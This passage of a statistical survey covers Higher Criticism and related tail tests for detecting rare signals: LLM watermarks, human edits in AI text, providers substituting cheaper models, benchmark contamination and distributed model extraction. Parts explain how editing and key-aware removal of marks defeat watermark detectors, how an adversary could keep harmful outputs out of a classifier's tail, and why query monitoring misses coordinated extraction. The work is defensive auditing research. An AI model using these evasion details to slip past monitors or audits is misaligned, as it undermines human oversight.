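HC's advantage can disappear at realistic text lengths. Aaronson's detector sums −log(1 − Y), and 1 − Y is the p-value, so it is Fisher's method. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, half of them still watermarked, and the model always gave its most likely token a probability of 99% and one alternative 1%. The count of p-values below 0.01 then rises by 3.2 standard deviations and Fisher's total by 2.4. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the detection threshold is about 4.0 for the trimmed HC and only 2.3 for Fisher's method, so Fisher's method detects the watermark more often. If the most likely token has a probability of 99.9%, the count rises by nearly three times as many standard deviations as the total, and HC detects the watermark more often.

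When p exceeds 1/2, so that fewer than about √n tokens keep their mark, Li and colleagues prove that no test works in the limit, however unpredictable the text. Their proof relies on the likelihood ratio being bounded, because a marked token is at most |W| times as likely as an unmarked one to produce a given p-value, where |W| is the vocabulary size. The same √n limit applies to a harm judge with only a few possible scores.

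The bound is loose for short texts because vocabularies are large. A token that the model gave a probability of one in 50,000 has a median p-value of 0.000014. In a text of 400 tokens, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.000025, so one surviving token of this kind would usually be enough to detect the watermark. Models seldom pick such tokens, but the example shows that √n is not a hard limit at this length.

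### Power in simulated and generated text

Li and colleagues found the predicted boundary in their simulations. With q fixed at 0.4, the sum of the two error probabilities rose from 0 to 1 around p = 0.3, more sharply for 10,000 tokens than for 100. They chose the threshold that minimised this sum in each setting, which a real detector cannot do.

The supplement to their paper covers HC separately, with 10,000 tokens and Δ = 0.01. When about 1,585 tokens kept their watermark, the trimmed HC centred around 8 and had a power of 96.5%. When 100 tokens kept it, the power at the same threshold was 8.7%. The model had not favoured about 16 of the watermarked tokens in the first case and about one in the second.

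Two small open models, OPT-1.3B and Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, generated 400-token continuations of 1,000 news articles. On 5,000 human-written texts, all the detectors had false-alarm rates between 0.6% and 1.4%, against a target of 1%. This accuracy comes entirely from the watermark key, and harm classifiers have no comparable record.

Power depended mostly on temperature, a setting that makes a model's token choices more varied as it increases. At a temperature of 0.1, where the model almost always picks the most likely token, the sum-based detectors missed about 60% of the texts and the best version of the truncated test missed about 30%. Only BJ and the version with s = 1.5 outperformed every sum-based detector at low temperatures. At 0.7, nearly every detector missed 1% of texts after about 50 tokens.

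Light editing makes watermarks much harder to detect. At a temperature of 0.3, replacing 5% of the words with synonyms cut an existing detector's power on 400 tokens from 87.8% to 64.7%. Each change can affect six tokens, so a 5% edit rate removes the mark from about a quarter of the text. When an editor who knew the key replaced the 5% of tokens that carried the strongest marks, power fell to 30.2%.

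Li and colleagues also measured how much editing each detector could withstand, using 100 prompts about well-known poems at a temperature of 1. When OPT-1.3B recited poems, HC could still detect the watermark after random substitution of 39.5% of tokens on average, compared with 38.0% for Aaronson's sum and 37.2% for BJ. With this model, HC tolerated more of every kind of edit than Aaronson's sum, by at most about 1.5 percentage points, and BJ tolerated less than either.

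Very few marks survive at these averages. At a substitution rate of 39.5%, the chance that a token and the five before it are all unchanged is about 5%, so the mark survives in roughly ten of the 200 tokens that the detector examined, slightly below √200 ≈ 14. The results also fit the pattern in simulated batches of normal scores, where HC did best with a few strong signals and BJ with many faint ones.

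### Other tests on the same p-values

*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compared HC with seven classical tests on three watermarks and three models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of Gumbel-max texts that each test missed at a 1% false-alarm rate, averaged over the models. The first column of results is for the best of several sum-based detectors. The comparison did not include BJ.

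| Temperature, length and editing | Best sum | HC | Anderson-Darling | Kuiper | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 200 tokens, none | 18.5 | 21.0 | 15.5 | 26.3 | 18.5 |
| 0.3, 400 tokens, none | 15.1 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.7, 200 tokens, none | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1.0, 250 tokens, 20% of words deleted | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| 1.0, 300 tokens, strongest 30% replaced | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
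| 1.0, 300 tokens, strongest 50% replaced | 38.0 | 34.7 | 29.7 | 14.6 | 26.8 |

HC performed well but was rarely the best test. The Anderson-Darling test, which averages the weighted gaps over all cut-offs instead of taking the largest, was at least as reliable in most settings. Differences of a few tenths of a point between the smaller figures mean little.

The last row matters more for an adversarial setting. Kuiper's test adds the largest shortfall of p-values to the largest excess, while HC counts only an excess of small ones. If an editor removes the strongest marks, too few small p-values remain for HC to detect, but the p-values still depart from uniform elsewhere. On Google's SynthID watermark, with half the values replaced, HC missed 83.8% of texts and Kuiper's test missed 0.1%. The experiment probably exaggerates the difference, because in this setting He, Shang and colleagues overwrote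 the highest values with random draws from the null distribution instead of rewriting any text. Still, somebody who knows a harm classifier could keep every harmful response out of its extreme tail. The auditor would then have to rely on large cut-offs, where errors in F0 matter most.

### Repeated phrases

P-values can be dependent even when the key is secret. If the same five tokens occur twice in a text, the hash function returns the same numbers, so if the same token follows both times, it gets the same p-value. Suppose a refrain occurs eight times in a human-written text of 400 tokens, and one of its tokens happens to have a p-value of 0.003. HC at that cut-off is then 6.2, well above its usual threshold. If ten tokens of the refrain repeat in this way, the chance that at least one has a p-value that low is 3%, so the refrain alone could push a 1% test above its intended false-alarm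 rate.

*Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that repetition in human text can increase false alarms. For the Gumbel-max watermark, the detector can fix this by keeping one copy of each repeated value, which leaves p-values that are independent and uniform. Where the paper's theory gives an explicit optimal rule, that rule also uses only the distinct values, so discarding copies loses little information.

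A finding by He, Shang and colleagues qualifies the low-temperature figures in the table. Models repeat themselves more at low temperatures, and this repetition helped the tests by distorting the distribution of p-values. Without the repeated values, the tests did slightly worse, about as well as the sum-based detectors. HC falsely flagged only 0.4% of their human-written web texts, so repetition caused no problem there, but code, lyrics and legal boilerplate are far more repetitive. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by watermarking a token only when the preceding context was new.

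### Marked tokens that lie together

HC and BJ ignore token order, which wastes evidence when a writer pastes a generated paragraph into a long document. Fifty watermarked tokens scattered over 5,000 are fewer than √n, so a test that ignores order may have little chance of finding them. If they form one passage, a detector can test each stretch of 50 tokens separately, and at a temperature of 0.7 most detectors succeed at about that length. Testing many stretches requires a stricter threshold, so the passage may have to be somewhat longer. An auditor could similarly look for clusters of harmful responses by user or by hour.

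*Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses clustering to measure how much of a text still carries a watermark. The method gives more weight to tokens whose neighbours also have unusual scores. It learns the weights from the size of each transformed score and keeps the sign for the test, because the signs of unmarked tokens' scores behave like coin tosses. It then gives a lower confidence bound on the marked share of any passage. The bounds hold for all passages at once, so a reader may choose which passages to examine after seeing the evidence.

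A positive lower bound for the whole document is equivalent to an alarm from a global test, but it also gives a minimum share of marked tokens. This would help an auditor who wants to know how much harm a batch contains, not only whether it contains any. The worked example provides little evidence about rare signals, though, because 38% of the tokens analyzed are marked (2,008 of 5,223, after excluding 231 of the document's 5,454 tokens for repeated contexts).

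### Human sentences in machine-written articles

An audit for harm is more like an early use of HC on text without a watermark. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (Kashtan and Kipnis, 2024; first circulated in 2023) tests whether a person has added a few sentences to an article that a language model wrote. Here, human-written sentences are the departures from the ordinary, machine-written ones.

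Their score is log-perplexity, the average surprise per token when another language model reads the sentence. Human sentences tend to score higher. The null distribution comes from other machine-written articles. Long sentences score lower on average, so they compute each sentence's p-value by comparing it with machine-written sentences of the same length. They leave out sentences of about ten tokens or fewer, which are too short to be informative.

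They also use a variant of HC that divides each excess by √((i/n)(1 − i/n)), where the usual formula has p(i) in place of i/n. This removes the heavy tail, because the first term can hardly exceed 1 however small the smallest p-value is, but it means that one blatant sentence can never raise an alarm by itself. In an article of 60 sentences, the 5% threshold is about 2.1, and HC needs at least five suspicious sentences to reach it.

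To measure the test's power, Kashtan and Kipnis mixed human-written sentences into machine-written encyclopedia introductions, news articles and scientific abstracts. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test began to have useful power when an article had 50 sentences and 10% of them were human-written. Power grew with the length of the article and the share of human-written sentences, and it varied among the three kinds of text.

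On encyclopedia-style articles, HC was more accurate in every setting than both a test based on the smallest p-value and a classifier trained on numerical representations of whole articles. Classifiers trained on word frequencies did not work at all.

The most informative results come from 18 short biographies that ChatGPT wrote and a human editor then revised. Each had 51 to 80 sentences, and the editor changed 10% to 29% of the sentences. Kashtan and Kipnis computed perplexity with GPT-2 and Phi-2 and set the 5% threshold by simulating uniform p-values.

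| Model used for scoring | Alarms on 18 edited articles | Alarms on 18 unedited articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0 |
| Phi-2 | 12 | 3 |

Three false alarms in 18 are more than the one expected, though chance would produce at least three about 6% of the time. The unusually low HC values are stronger evidence of a faulty null. With GPT-2, six of the 18 unedited articles had HC values below the 5th percentile of the simulated articles, where about one would be expected. Some biographies were evidently easier to predict than the calibration articles. Accuracy also differed strongly between topics in their larger experiments, and they note that the first sentence of a paragraph tends to score higher than the rest. Matching sentences by length was therefore not enough to give every article the same null distribution.

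Comparing each article with its own unedited version worked much better, because subject and style were the same in both. With both models, all 18 edited biographies had a higher HC value than their unedited versions. For an auditor, the nearest equivalent is the paired comparison with a reference model.

The Bonferroni test flagged none of the biographies, edited or not, mainly because there were too few calibration sentences. Most sentence lengths had only about a hundred, so p-values could not fall much below 0.01, but a 50-sentence article would have needed a p-value of 0.001 or lower to be flagged.

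When HC raises an alarm, Kashtan and Kipnis list every sentence whose p-value is below the cut-off that maximizes HC. For an article on Welsh corgis, the list wrongly included the opening sentence, which ChatGPT had written, so being listed is weak evidence that any one sentence was edited.

### Harm without a key

The mathematics of rare marks applies unchanged to harmful responses, but the null distribution does not. A key holder can rescore a suspicious text with thousands of random keys. If the text was written without the watermark, its score under the real key is one more draw from the same distribution. The key holder can therefore set a valid threshold for that text, one that accounts for its repeated phrases and unusual vocabulary. An auditor can't do the same for a model response, because there is no way to redraw the score it would have received if it had been harmless.

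The watermark's designers also chose the rule that links tokens to the key, so they can calculate the distribution of p-values for marked tokens, given any set of token probabilities, and predict how long a text must be for the watermark to be detected. Harmful responses follow no such rule, so an auditor cannot calculate F1 in this way.

The fractions in these experiments are also large for an audit. Ten marked tokens in 200 and five human sentences in 50 have rarity exponents of about 0.57 and 0.59. In a batch of a million responses, the same exponents correspond to roughly 400 and 300 harmful ones. In theory, trying every cut-off should help most in this range, and the results are encouraging when the null is right. They offer no direct evidence about a batch of a million with only ten harmful responses.

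## Experiments with a known share of odd items mixed into a batch

A customer who pays for access to a named language model has a problem much like the auditor's, with no secret key to fix the null distribution. The provider can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model, and the customer sees only the text that comes back. The cheaper model's responses, called foreign here, correspond to the harmful ones in an audit. Researchers can mix foreign and ordinary responses in known proportions and measure how large the foreign share must be for a test to detect it.

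### Counting responses that look foreign

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments on two models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. Their weights are public, so an auditor can run the advertised model locally and calculate the probability it assigns to each token of a response.

The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. High surprisal alone proves little, because a request for a poem leaves many more choices open than a request for a sum. The score therefore compares the surprisal of a response with what the advertised model would produce itself:

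z = Σ (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ σ_t²).

Here s_t is the surprisal of token t, H_t is its expected value if the advertised model generates the token, and σ_t² is its variance. For a response from the advertised model, z has mean zero and is approximately standard normal if the response is long enough. Another model tends to generate some tokens to which the advertised model assigns low probability, which raises z.

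All these quantities depend on the temperature, which a provider may change without telling anyone. The test tries 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80 and keeps the one at which the scores in the batch add up to nearly zero. This largely removes the effect of any change that applies to every response, while individual odd responses still stand out. The auditor counts the responses with z above 3 and flags the provider if there are too many.

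Like Efron's empirical null, this alignment estimates part of the null distribution from the batch, so foreign responses can distort the estimate. On short Qwen responses, a 10% share of foreign responses raises the average fitted temperature from 0.50 to 0.57, and a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens look less surprising. Alignment also discards any evidence in the batch average.

Honest providers may change the temperature, exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repetition, add standing instructions (a system prompt) or store the weights at lower precision, so the null is composite. Mei and colleagues generated responses locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, depending on the model and the response length. For each configuration, they simulated 2,000 honest audits and took the 95th percentile of the count. They used the largest of these percentiles as the threshold, which keeps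 the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every configuration in the pool, apart from simulation error.

They cite Donoho and Jin for the idea of testing for an excess of large scores, but they use one fixed cut-off, whereas Higher Criticism takes a maximum over many. Their test is therefore evidence for tail counting in general and only indirectly for Higher Criticism.

Mei and colleagues measured false alarms on 26 honest endpoints (a provider's access points for a model) on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, without knowing the endpoints' exact settings. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, and most were below 1%. These low rates depended on including five configurations that penalise repetition or reuse of words. Without them, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short responses. The test also flagged another endpoint, which openly adds its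 own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones.

The table gives power in per cent for seven of the 16 combinations of substitute and response length. Short responses have at most 30 tokens and long ones up to 400. The first figure in each pair is for 200 requests and the second is for 400.

| Advertised model and response length | Substitute | 5% foreign | 10% foreign | 25% foreign |
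|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | Previous release, outside provider | 9 / 17 | 33 / 62 | 73 / 96 |
| Qwen, short | Previous release, developer's platform | 11 / 22 | 42 / 71 | 78 / 98 |
| Qwen, short | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76 / 96 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen, long | Previous release, outside provider | 19 / 30 | 69 / 93 | 98 / 100 |
| Qwen, long | Previous release, developer's platform | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 7 |
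| Gemma, short | Smaller Gemma sibling | 29 / 51 | 89 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Gemma, long | Smaller Gemma sibling | 95 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

With 200 requests and a 10% foreign share, power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations. Detection clearly failed for long responses from the previous Qwen release on its developer's platform, where power never exceeded 7%, even with about 100 foreign responses among 400. The same release from an outside provider was easy to detect at that share, so the developer's settings probably made the responses look typical of the newer model.

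Extra requests help little when foreign responses rarely score above 3. An auditor would have the same difficulty detecting a kind of harm that the classifier scores much like ordinary responses.

The mixtures were also somewhat idealised. The foreign responses came from commercial endpoints, but the ordinary ones came from the local copy at its default settings.

### The price of a composite null

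If z followed a normal curve, 200 honest responses would contain 0.27 scores above 3 on average, and an alarm at two or more such scores would keep the false-alarm rate near 3%. The actual thresholds are between six and nine. On short Qwen responses, the largest 95th percentile of this count is seven, which implies that about 1.6% to 2% of honest responses score above 3 under the most extreme legitimate configuration, compared with 0.13% under a normal curve.

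Larger batches do not remove this handicap. Suppose 2% of responses score above 3 under the most extreme legitimate configuration, 1% under the settings the provider actually uses, and 21% when the cheaper model writes them. If the cheaper model writes 5% of the batch, the provider's total rises to 2%, the same as under the most extreme legitimate configuration. At this cut-off, no number of requests will reliably reveal a share below 5%. With a single known null distribution, the smallest detectable share would keep shrinking as the batch grows.

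Tests that compare whole distributions are affected more. The rank test described earlier, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, scores each response by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks when the reference model orders tokens from most to least likely. This score separated models better than four alternatives.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare a sample from the provider with one from a reference copy of the model. Their test estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures whether responses to the same prompt agree in more token positions when they come from the same source than when they come from different sources. They designed the test for changes that affect every response. With about ten samples for each of 25 prompts, it had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models, and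 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models.

Mei and colleagues adapted the Higher Criticism and Berk-Jones tests and calibrated them on the same legitimate configurations they used for their own method. With 200 short responses, 10% of them foreign, both tests had zero power. In a separate check with ten responses per prompt, the MMD test still had zero power when 25% of the responses were foreign.

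The composite null is the likely reason. A change of temperature alters every response a little and can move a whole-distribution statistic further than a 10% share of foreign responses does. If the threshold is set high enough to allow for temperature changes, the test misses the foreign responses. Both tests may still be useful against a single known null distribution.

Ignoring legitimate variation causes the opposite error, a false alarm. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested several auditing methods on five honest models under six combinations of role instructions, temperature and retrieved documents. The MMD test raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials, while their method raised none. Their method uses questions about obscure numerical facts that a model repeatedly answers the same way, even if wrongly, and counts how many answers change.

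A score that legitimate changes barely affect is better than a high threshold set to allow for them. In an audit, the equivalent would be a judge whose scores for harmless responses depend little on topic, length or style.

### Averages and extreme scores

An experiment in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) shows more directly what averaging can hide. The paper's method checks whether a provider is running a model correctly. The provider and the verifier share a random seed, so the verifier can recalculate which token the provider should have chosen at each step. Each token scores zero if it matches the verifier's choice, as over 98% do. Otherwise, the score measures how far the token falls behind that choice. Honest providers also have some mismatches, because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

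Karvonen and colleagues simulated a sampling bug. At 1% of tokens, the software chose at random between the two most likely tokens instead of using the model's probabilities. Many of these choices matched the correct token, so the bug changed fewer than 1% of tokens.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was enough to detect the bug. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest scores varied more between types of hardware, the average did not separate buggy batches from a pool of honest ones.

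They then set every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero, clipped the most extreme scores, and averaged the result. With batches of 10,000 tokens, this separated the buggy and honest batches almost perfectly at a 1% false-alarm rate. An honest batch of that size has about one score above the 99.99th percentile, so the rule acts like a weighted count of p-values below 1/n, which are the ones the trimmed HC leaves out.

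This result comes from one bug in one model, and a narrower null distribution also solved the problem. When the verifier and the provider used the same hardware and software, the ordinary average detected the bug within a few thousand tokens.

Researchers partly choose what range of behaviour counts as honest. Karvonen and colleagues left one software library out of their main honest pool because its deviations were about as large as those from a fault they wanted to detect. They recommend monitoring several ways of combining scores, since different faults affect different parts of the distribution. An auditor who monitors several combinations needs a joint threshold, as does one who uses several cut-offs.

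### How the cost grows as the share shrinks

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, worked out how many queries it takes to detect a small share of answers from a different model. Their method, IRIS, prompts a model for random digits or strings, because models have characteristic biases when generating them. A classifier scores each answer, and an answer that would be unusual for the advertised model is a "tell".

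Let ε be the foreign share and q the probability that a foreign response is a tell. If ordinary responses almost never produce one, a single tell is enough for an alarm. The chance of at least one in m queries is 1 − (1 − εq)^m, so to keep the probability of a miss below δ the auditor needs about

m = log(1/δ) / (εq)

queries, and halving the foreign share doubles the cost. If ordinary responses also produce tells, the foreign ones must exceed the chance variation in the count, and halving the share roughly quadruples the cost.

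In one diagnostic, Zhang and colleagues measured how many queries it took to rank batches with foreign responses above honest batches 95% of the time. The median was about 64 queries at a 5% share, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. At each of these sizes, a batch contained about three foreign responses on average, so the evidence came from a few distinctive answers.

Unlike this diagnostic, the version proposed for practical use fixes a false-alarm threshold, and the number of queries it needs grows at the faster rate. With 80 queries and a 30% share, it had an average power of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover the 218 of 272 pairs of models that differed enough in their answers. In the other pairs, either the two models were close relatives or the advertised model's answers were not distinctive.

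Fang and colleagues also simulated partial substitution. Their paired test asks each group of questions twice and compares the answers with a stored reference check. It reached 95% power when 15% to 34% of requests went to a budget model, or when 22% to 55% went to a model of the same class as the advertised one.

The favourable formula for the number of responses needed would suit a harm audit. If 0.1% of responses are harmful and half of those exceed a high cut-off, about 6,000 responses give a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful response above it. But keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% requires that no more than about one harmless response in 600,000 exceed the cut-off. A judge that sometimes gives harmless crime fiction its top score will not meet this condition.

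### A limit from the chi-square distance

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, study how the share of odd items, their distinctiveness and the batch size together limit every test. The odd items are test questions that were in the model's training data, a problem called benchmark contamination. The model usually assigns a higher probability to these questions, so their scores come from a different distribution.

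Let α be the fraction of questions that the model has seen, m the number of questions in the audit, and P0 and P1 the score distributions for unseen and seen questions. With r as the likelihood ratio of P1 to P0, the other important quantity is ρ, where

ρ² = E0[(r − 1)²]

is the chi-square distance between P1 and P0, and E0 is an average over unseen questions. If seen and unseen questions score alike, ρ is zero and no test can work, however large α is.

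The limit follows from a short calculation. Each score contributes a factor 1 + α(r − 1) to the likelihood ratio for the whole batch. Under P0 the average of r is 1, so the factor has an average of 1 and a mean square of 1 + α²ρ². For m independent questions the mean squares multiply, and the chi-square distance between contaminated and clean batches is

(1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1.

A test's power can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two kinds of batch give to any event. This distance is at most half the square root of the chi-square distance, so

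power ≤ false-alarm rate + ½ √((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1).

When α²ρ² is small, (1 + α²ρ²)^m is close to exp(α²ρ²m), so the limit depends only on the product αρ√m. If this product is 0.2, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has at most about 15% power. If the product tends to zero as the batch grows, no test can do better than chance.

The same product determines the best achievable result when α is small and ρ stays bounded. An auditor who knows r can average r − 1 over the batch. The seen questions raise this average by αρ², and its standard deviation is ρ/√m, so the shift is αρ√m standard deviations.

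In the normal model, ρ² equals exp(μ²) − 1, and setting αρ√m to 1 gives the first branch of the detection boundary. For rarer signals the bound still holds but is loose, because ρ then depends mainly on scores so extreme that few batches contain one.

The two hypothetical harm classifiers compared earlier have different values of ρ, about 19 for the one with an AUC of 0.80 and 3 for the one with an AUC of 0.95. This is why detection with the 0.95 classifier requires more harmful responses. In a batch of 10,000 with 0.1% harmful responses, αρ√m is 1.9 for the 0.80 classifier and 0.3 for the 0.95 classifier. No test on the 0.95 classifier's scores can have more than about 20% power for this batch at a 5% false-alarm rate.

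### Planning how many items to test

The auditor seldom knows r, but can measure how well a particular score works. Shihab and colleagues define the efficacy e of a score as the difference between its averages for seen and unseen questions, divided by its standard deviation for unseen ones. Efficacy can never exceed ρ. For a test on the average score, a normal approximation gives the number of questions needed for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate:

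m ≈ (2.49 / (αe))².

With an efficacy of 4, this calls for about ten questions at 20% contamination and nearly 390,000 at 0.1%.

To test the formula, the researchers further trained small open models on a random half of a body of text, then mixed documents from both halves in known proportions. They checked that a classifier given only the text could not tell the halves apart, since differences in content might otherwise explain any difference in scores. Nine of the 12 combinations of model and text source, which they call channels, passed this check.

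The formula failed in all nine cases. Its recommended number of items was meant to give 80% power, but actual power ranged from 1% to 74%, and the median recommendation was only 59% of the number needed. The efficacy estimates had carried over fairly well to new data in earlier tests, so Shihab and colleagues suspect that the failure came from the normal approximation in small batches and the conservative permutation test, though they did not separate the two causes. One clear weakness is that a batch of ten items with 20% contamination has about a one in nine chance of containing no contaminated items.

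A slower planner worked much better. It draws scores from labelled seen and unseen examples, assembles artificial batches and runs the actual test on them, increasing the batch size until power is high enough. In eight channels, its recommended sizes gave 78.5% to 92% power, using one to two times as many items as necessary. It gave no recommendation for the ninth channel, where the formula's batch size of 22 items had given 1% power.

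An auditor with labelled harmful responses could plan a BJ or HC test in the same way. Without such a calculation, the auditor can conclude little from a batch that passes, because the test may have had almost no chance of detecting harmful responses. The calculation applies only to harmful responses that score like the labelled ones.

Shihab and colleagues also derived a lower confidence bound on α that works for any score distribution, but it never rose above zero in their audits. Such a bound is poorly suited to small shares because it needs so much data. They calculate that certifying contamination of 10% to 20% would take between 3,500 and 79,000 items in each of three groups: the audit itself, known unseen items and known seen items.

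### Collections that contain some training documents

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, tested whether collections of 30, 50 or 100 documents included any that a model had trained on. The planted share of training documents ranged from 10% to 100%.

Evidence that a long document was in the training data may appear in only a few passages, so each document can be treated as a small batch. Niu and colleagues split each document into chunks, calculate a p-value for each chunk from known non-training text, and average cot(πp), which becomes very large when p is tiny. On scientific papers, this flagged 15.6% of training documents at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 7.4% for an average of the chunk scores. The two methods had almost the same AUC, 75.5% and 76.0%, so AUC again did not reflect the difference at a low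 false-positive rate.

For the collection as a whole, they use the energy distance between its document scores and those of known non-training documents:

2E|U − V| − E|U − U′| − E|V − V′|.

U and U′ are scores drawn independently from the collection, and V and V′ are scores drawn independently from the reference documents. The distance is zero only if the two score distributions are the same. Shuffling the documents between the two groups gives a threshold for the distance.

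On synthetic educational text used to further train a model, the test flagged 9.1% to 26.2% of collections when 10% of the documents were training documents, and 96.7% to 100% when half were. The nominal false-alarm rate was 5%, so the results with 10% training documents were only modestly better than chance.

Simply counting the documents above a cut-off might have done slightly better than the energy test at the lower share. In this experiment, 39% of training documents exceeded a cut-off that 5% of other documents exceeded. In a collection of 100 with ten training documents, an alarm triggered by ten or more documents above the cut-off would go off about a third of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 3% if the cut-off were known exactly. The energy test compares whole distributions and also reacts to unusually low scores.

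Niu and colleagues also tried to identify the individual training documents in a collection, which was much harder than flagging the collection. On the scientific papers, when half the documents were training documents, the energy test flagged about 75% of collections of 30 documents and all collections of 100. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, with a 10% limit on the expected share of mistakes among the documents it flagged, found fewer than 10% of the training documents.

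All these guarantees require the reference documents to be exchangeable with the non-training documents in the collection. If the joint distribution of scores differs from an exchangeable one by a total variation distance of δ, the false-alarm rate can rise by up to δ. In an experiment on medical questions, changing the mix of answer lengths in the reference documents raised the share of mistaken identifications above the 10% limit.

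### From one in ten to one in a thousand

The shares these tests detect are much larger than the harm rates that would worry an auditor. The table lists the number of planted items as well as their share, because both affect detection.

| Experiment | Batch | Planted share | Planted items | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues, 13 of 16 combinations | 200 responses | 10% | about 20 | at least 69% |
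| Zhang and colleagues, fixed threshold | 80 responses | 30% | about 24 | 85% on average |
| Karvonen and colleagues, extreme scores only | 10,000 tokens | under 1% | under 100 | nearly 100% |
| Niu and colleagues, synthetic text | 30 to 100 documents | 50% | 15 to 50 | 97% to 100% |

Except perhaps for the sampling bug, these batches contain more than √n planted items. In the normal model, testing the average score should therefore work as well as searching the tail. Tail counts did better in two of the experiments because the null distribution was uncertain and legitimate variation affected the average more than the extremes. The standard theory leaves out this practical reason to use tail tests.

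The same uncertainty is a serious obstacle at lower rates. At 0.1%, a batch of 10,000 responses contains about ten foreign ones. With the cut-off of 3 that Mei and colleagues used, the most extreme legitimate configuration for short Qwen responses would by itself produce 160 to 200 scores above the cut-off, and ten more would go unnoticed.

The auditor could apply HC or BJ further into the tail, but would first have to know how often ordinary responses score that high under every legitimate configuration. Estimating a tail probability of 0.0001 to within 10% takes about a million ordinary responses for each configuration. If one response in a million is harmful, the auditor also needs about three million responses from the audited model to have a 95% chance that the batch contains at least one harmful one.

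## Tests on logs of real users

A company that runs a chatbot has plenty of ordinary traffic for calibrating a test, but that traffic changes from week to week and its users do not act independently. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tried Higher Criticism under these conditions. The test detected almost nothing and raised far too many false alarms.

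Khilar looked for groups of accounts that jointly copy a model, not for harmful responses. Anyone who collects enough answers from an expensive model can train a cheaper one to imitate it, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that this kind of copying had involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Here the batch is a week of traffic, each item is an account, and the copying accounts take the place of the harmful responses.

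### Higher Criticism on a year of chats

The data come from WildChat, a public log of conversations between OpenAI models and people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access. Khilar used about a million user messages from April 2023 to April 2024, treated each IP address as an account, and kept accounts with at least ten messages in a week. The last 24 weeks were the test weeks.

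In each test window, Khilar replaced 50 ordinary accounts with 50 planted ones that worked through a shared set of prompts. The planted accounts made up 14% to 50% of the window. Each sent about 33 messages a week, as many as a typical ordinary account, for a total of about 1,640.

HC took one p-value per account as input. Its threshold was based on the eight preceding weeks of real traffic, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. A campaign counted as detected only if the test fired with the planted accounts present and not on the same window without them. The table gives the percentage of campaigns that HC and three other tests detected, by the kind of prompt the planted accounts sent.

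| Test | Generated maths problems | Generated coding problems | Broad mix of instructions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC on account p-values | at most 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Group test | 93 | 62 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Test on all traffic together | 71 | 46 | 0 | 4.1 |
| MMD test | 60 | 32 | 1 | 11.6 |

### Why the p-values held no signal

The planted accounts were unusual only as a group, because their messages resembled one another more than ordinary messages do. The evidence is the similarity between pairs of messages. The 1,640 messages form about 1.34 million pairs, but only 2% of them are within a single account. A test that reduces each account to a p-value computed from its own messages discards the other 98%.

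Khilar gives a general version of this argument. Let S be a measure of how concentrated a set of messages is by topic, with S = 1 for independent messages. If a campaign as a whole has concentration S and its messages fall at random into K accounts, each account has a concentration of about

1 + (S − 1)/K.

With 50 accounts and S = 11, for example, each account has a concentration of 1.2. A user who asks only about chemistry homework all week can easily exceed that.

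The window of 101 to 364 accounts included fifty planted ones, which is several times √n and enough in theory to detect even quite faint signals. HC failed because the planted accounts' p-values had nearly the same distribution as everyone else's, and BJ or any other test on those p-values would have failed too. In a separate experiment with an image classifier and simulated accounts, Khilar found that HC was sufficient when a few accounts sent many queries each, because the unusual behaviour was then visible in single accounts, as HC requires.

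### Why clean weeks set off alarms

The threshold came from whole weeks of real traffic, so it allowed for correlation between accounts as long as that correlation stayed the same, but the correlation changed in later weeks. Those weeks also contained more extreme individual users than any calibration week, and most of the test statistics changed with the number of active accounts. When Khilar set thresholds once, on early weeks, they flagged 12% of later clean weeks.

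The usual shortcut, resampling individual accounts to build a null distribution, also failed. Ordinary users often send similar requests without intending to coordinate. Hundreds of students work on the same homework, and a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. Resampling accounts one at a time breaks up these clusters and so understates how much traffic varies in ordinary weeks. In the simulated experiment, this caused a test on all traffic together to raise a false alarm in every clean window.

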